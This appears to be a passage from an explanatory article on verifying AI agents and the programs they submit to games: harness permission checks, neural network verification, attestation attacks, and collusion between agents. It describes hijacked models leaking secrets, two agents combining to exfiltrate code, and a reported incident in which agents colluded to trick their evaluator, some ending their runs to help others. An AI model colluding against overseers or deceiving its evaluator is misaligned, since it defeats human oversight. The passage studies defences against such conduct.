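Lean theorems cover the harness's central checks. For example, no path that a file tool accepts can lead outside the agent's folders, and an agent can't give itself more authority. Under the default settings, a tool always goes to review if its effects can be neither undone nor limited in advance by a token. However, Eisenach and colleagues state that they have no theorem about a whole session, and they only argue that the checks fit together. An automatic test during each build, not a theorem, keeps code from forging tokens. A hijacked model can also do harm within its grant, for example by publishing a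 password if it may both read the password and publish files.

These limits cost a good deal of capability. Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 computer tasks.

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command line and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only tools whose effects are undoable or limited in advance | 27.0% |

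The difference between the last two rows is the loss from giving up the command line. The researchers attribute the gap between the first two rows to L3M itself, which nobody had tuned yet. Having a second model review every command left the success rate about the same but took roughly 85% more model calls.

L3M can also limit how much an untrusted text influences an agent. A separate model with no permissions reads a web page in the agent's place and answers "yes", "no" or "unclear". The harness treats any other reply as "unclear", so the page can pass on at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits per call, as long as timing and failures reveal nothing more. The ten-line program similarly limits a hijacked model to choosing between C and D, but that is the only decision a player makes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the limit offers little protection there.

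### Verifying the network itself

Researchers can also prove things about neural networks directly. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the property they study most is local robustness. If a network correctly puts an input $x_0$ in class $c$, local robustness requires that every input close to $x_0$ also gets class $c$:

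$$\forall x:\ \|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(x) = c.$$

For a photograph, this can mean that no change of at most $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value changes the label.

The leading tools calculate bounds on what each layer can output, and they have the same problem as Linux's eBPF verifier. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the next adds $y_1$ and $y_2$. The sum is $2x_1$, so it lies between −2 and 2. A tool that tracks only ranges computes a range of −2 to 2 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$, so it bounds their sum between −4 and 4. Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs, but they need a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved the peak memory by splitting the work between two graphics processors, but this made the bounds much looser for deeper networks. Splitting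 only the storage of the weights kept the bounds identical and still saved 34–39% of the memory.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes what current tools attempt. The largest network in the competition classifies images and has 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. But language models are transformers, and the two transformers in the transformer benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify, and the two networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The task was to prove that changes of at most 1/255 to each pixel value do not change the label. Kimi K2, one of the language models that predicted strategies from their code in an earlier experiment, has about a trillion parameters,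 more than ten million times as many as either benchmark transformer.

Even with much faster tools, the host would still have to work out what to prove. The competition's other properties include the stability of a drone's controller and limits on the error of a network that helps to search a database. In each case, someone can write down the range of inputs as numbers, but nobody knows how to do this for "every program that deserves cooperation". A proof that the model answers "C" to one prompt and all its near neighbours wouldn't cover the next opponent.

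A proof may also describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Rounding can change the outcome close to the boundary of a property.

### Running something other than the checked program

A dishonest submitter can create a much bigger difference between the verified program and the one that runs. It submits a cooperative program with a valid proof, waits for the opponent's program to read the proof and cooperate, and then runs a program that defects. If both players can do this freely, neither can use the other's proof to predict its move. Each swap is an undetectable deviation as Duclaux and colleagues define it, so by their theorem the players are in effect playing the ordinary game, where both defect.

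The link between the checked program and the running one doesn't have to be perfect to make swapping in a defector unprofitable. Suppose a swap goes unnoticed with probability $s$, and the opponent defects if it notices the swap. Swapping in a defector then earns $5s + (1 - s) = 1 + 4s$ points on average, which is more than the 3 points for cooperating only if $s$ is above 1/2. But a player who cooperates with an unnoticed defector still gets 0.

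There are several ways to make the link.

| Method | What it connects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The checked file and the file about to run | Nobody can find two files with the same hash, and the machine runs the file it hashed |
| Reproducible build | The source code and the compiled program | Independent people can rebuild an identical file, and their compilers don't share a flaw |
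| Execution on a blockchain | The published code and its results | Enough of the network's operators are honest, and the owner can't redirect calls to other code |
| Hardware attestation | A program and the processor running it | The manufacturer is trustworthy, and nobody can extract the signing key |
| Zero-knowledge proof of execution | A program, its inputs and its output | The cryptography and the software that implements it are sound |

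In L3M, a person reads and approves a Makefile, which contains instructions for building software. L3M then stores a hash covering the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the contents of files, and in practice any edit changes it, so the approval lapses if an agent edits any of them. The agent also can't pass arguments to an approved Makefile, since these could change what it does without changing its text.

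A hash covers only the files it was computed from. The hash of the ten-line program stays the same when the provider replaces the model behind `ask_model`, even though the program may then play quite differently.

Running the program on a blockchain makes it harder to swap for another because many computers run the published code and compare results. They must all get the same answer, so the program usually can't query a language model directly and has to rely on an outside service that the host must trust. Many smart contracts also forward calls to a second contract that the owner can replace. If only the first contract is verified, the owner can still change what the program does.

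With hardware attestation, a processor hashes the program it loads and signs the result with a secret key that only genuine chips should have. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University described WireTap, an attack on SGX, Intel's system for running programs in protected memory. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. SGX on these servers always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out the signing key. With the key, they could produce valid signatures for programs that weren't running in protected memory.

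Intel doesn't expect SGX to withstand attacks by people with physical access to the machine. That may be reasonable for a company renting computers in a guarded data centre. But in a program game the submitter may own the computer, which gives physical access to the person with the best reason to forge an attestation.

Zero-knowledge proofs let anyone check that a program with a particular hash produced a particular output from particular inputs, without trusting the submitter's hardware. They can also keep the program or some of the inputs secret. Making the proof takes far more computing than running the program, which is a serious obstacle for large language models. And a proof that a particular model answered "D" doesn't show that the answer was a good one.

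### Correct programs that fail together

Suppose the right program does run. This one exchanges promises with the other player's program before it moves:

```python
def play(receive, send):
    receive()                  # waits for the other side's promise
    send("I will cooperate")
    return "C"
```

The specification requires that the program never promise first, and that once it receives a promise, it promise in return and cooperate. The code clearly meets both requirements, and it works well with any partner who promises first. But two copies wait for each other forever. If the game counts a missing move as a defection, each player gets 1 point instead of 3.

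Any two programs that meet this specification get stuck in the same way, so improving the code would not help. To avoid this, one of them would have to promise first, which its specification forbids. The host can find this problem only by considering the two specifications together.

Two programs can also jointly break a rule that neither breaks alone. Eisenach and colleagues describe an agent that can read a company's private source code but has no network access, and a second agent that can search the web but can't read the code. Each can provably stay within its own limits. But if they can exchange messages, the first can send the code to the second, which can put it in a web request.

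To limit the leak, the private agent can pad everything it sends to a fixed total of $k$ bytes. Let $S$ be the source code, $M$ the private agent's messages, $E$ everything the second agent sends out, and $Z$ the public information. If $E$ depends on $S$ only through $M$, then

$$I(S; E \mid Z) \;\le\; I(S; M \mid Z) \;\le\; H(M \mid Z) \;\le\; 8k \text{ bits}.$$

Here $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H$ is how much information the messages can contain. The bound holds no matter how much the second agent sends. Messages must have a fixed length because their length can carry information too, and so can their timing. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' permissions alone don't establish these conditions, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit of this kind.

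### Assumptions about other programs

It's often easier for a host to prove each program's guarantee under an assumption about the others than to analyse every combination of programs from scratch. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. If one program guarantees $G_1$ whatever the others do, and a second guarantees $G_2$ as long as $G_1$ holds, then both $G_1$ and $G_2$ hold when the two programs run together.

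Relying on conditional guarantees is risky when each program's promise depends on the other's. Each copy of the waiting program is guaranteed to make its promise if the other copy does. Both guarantees can hold even if neither copy makes its promise, which is the case here.

Some circular arguments do work. Tit for Tat cooperates in round 1 without assuming anything. It also guarantees that if the opponent cooperated in every round up to $n$, it will cooperate in round $n+1$. When both players submit it, each relies on the other's promise, but only for earlier rounds. Both cooperate in round 1, so both cooperate in round 2, and by induction they always cooperate. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a proof rule based on this idea in 1981. It suits safety properties, which always fail at some definite point, because the host can ask which program would be the first to break its promise.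 With "eventually promises" there may be no first failure to find. (Two DupocBots also depend on each other without any delay, but they act on proofs, and Löb's theorem resolves the circle.)

Promises that seem to combine easily still need checking. In L3M, an agent can create other agents and pass on part of its authority. Eisenach and colleagues found that an agent one level below the top can have authority outside the original grant, because a new agent also gets access to its creator's own branches of the code, which the creator's grant doesn't list. They proved a corrected bound that includes these additions.

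For a fixed group of programs with finite memory, a host can in principle check every joint state, just as it can for two. If the group can be of any size, there may be no method. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every system built from $n$ finite components, whether it meets its specification for all $n$. Each component can store one cell of a computer's memory, so $n$ components together can simulate a computation that needs up to $n$ cells. If the system is built to break its specification when the computation finishes, it meets the specification for every $n$ exactly when the computation never finishes. An algorithm that could always decide this would solve the halting problem.

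As with Rice's theorem, this doesn't prevent proofs about particular systems. A host can show by induction that any number of Tit for Tat players, matched in pairs, will cooperate. But tests with three, ten or fifty programs don't establish what fifty-one will do.

### Agreements against an overseer

Cooperation between the players may not be a good outcome if someone outside the game wants them to compete. Suppose an overseer asks two AI agents to check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's misconduct. Both are better off if both keep quiet than if both report, but each is tempted to report. The agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means staying silent, and the overseer wants them to defect.

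Duclaux and colleagues had this kind of collusion in mind when they studied how much information programs need about each other. In their experiments, a program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing, rather than its opponent's source code. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least $\alpha$, its level of caution. Transparency $t$ is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that this information removes, from 0 to 1. The researchers used two kinds of signal, one based on similar behavior and the other on similar code.

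For each level of caution, full cooperation became an equilibrium at some threshold of transparency and remained one at every higher level tested. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. With $\alpha$ at 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at $t = 0.47$, and a fully cooperative one appeared at $t = 0.48$. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. In simulations where high-scoring programs spread, populations ended up fully cooperative exactly when transparency was at or above the threshold.

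The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption about how long it takes to prove that a search fails, which is an unsolved problem. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency always supports more cooperation in other games. They expect to see the effect in advanced language models but haven't tested any.

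Reports on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 describe AI agents working together to trick the system evaluating them. Some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others. The incident shows that AI agents can collude, but it isn't evidence that proofs or source code made the collusion possible, since agents may cooperate for other reasons, such as similar training.

Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers should control how much agents can learn about each other. For example, an overseer might read both agents' code but keep each agent from reading the other's. Limiting what agents know about each other could be hard, because two agents built on the same model already know a lot. It would also prevent agreements that people want, such as one between two companies' agents to stop sabotaging each other.

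The specification "this program will cooperate with me" is the same whether the players are keeping a peace treaty or fixing prices, so proofs can support harmful agreements as well as good ones. An overseer can also use commitments, by accepting only agents that provably report misconduct. Such an agent can't credibly promise to stay silent, so a partner that stays silent only with proof that the other will too will also report. But the overseer first has to specify what counts as misconduct and make sure that the agents it checked are the ones that run.
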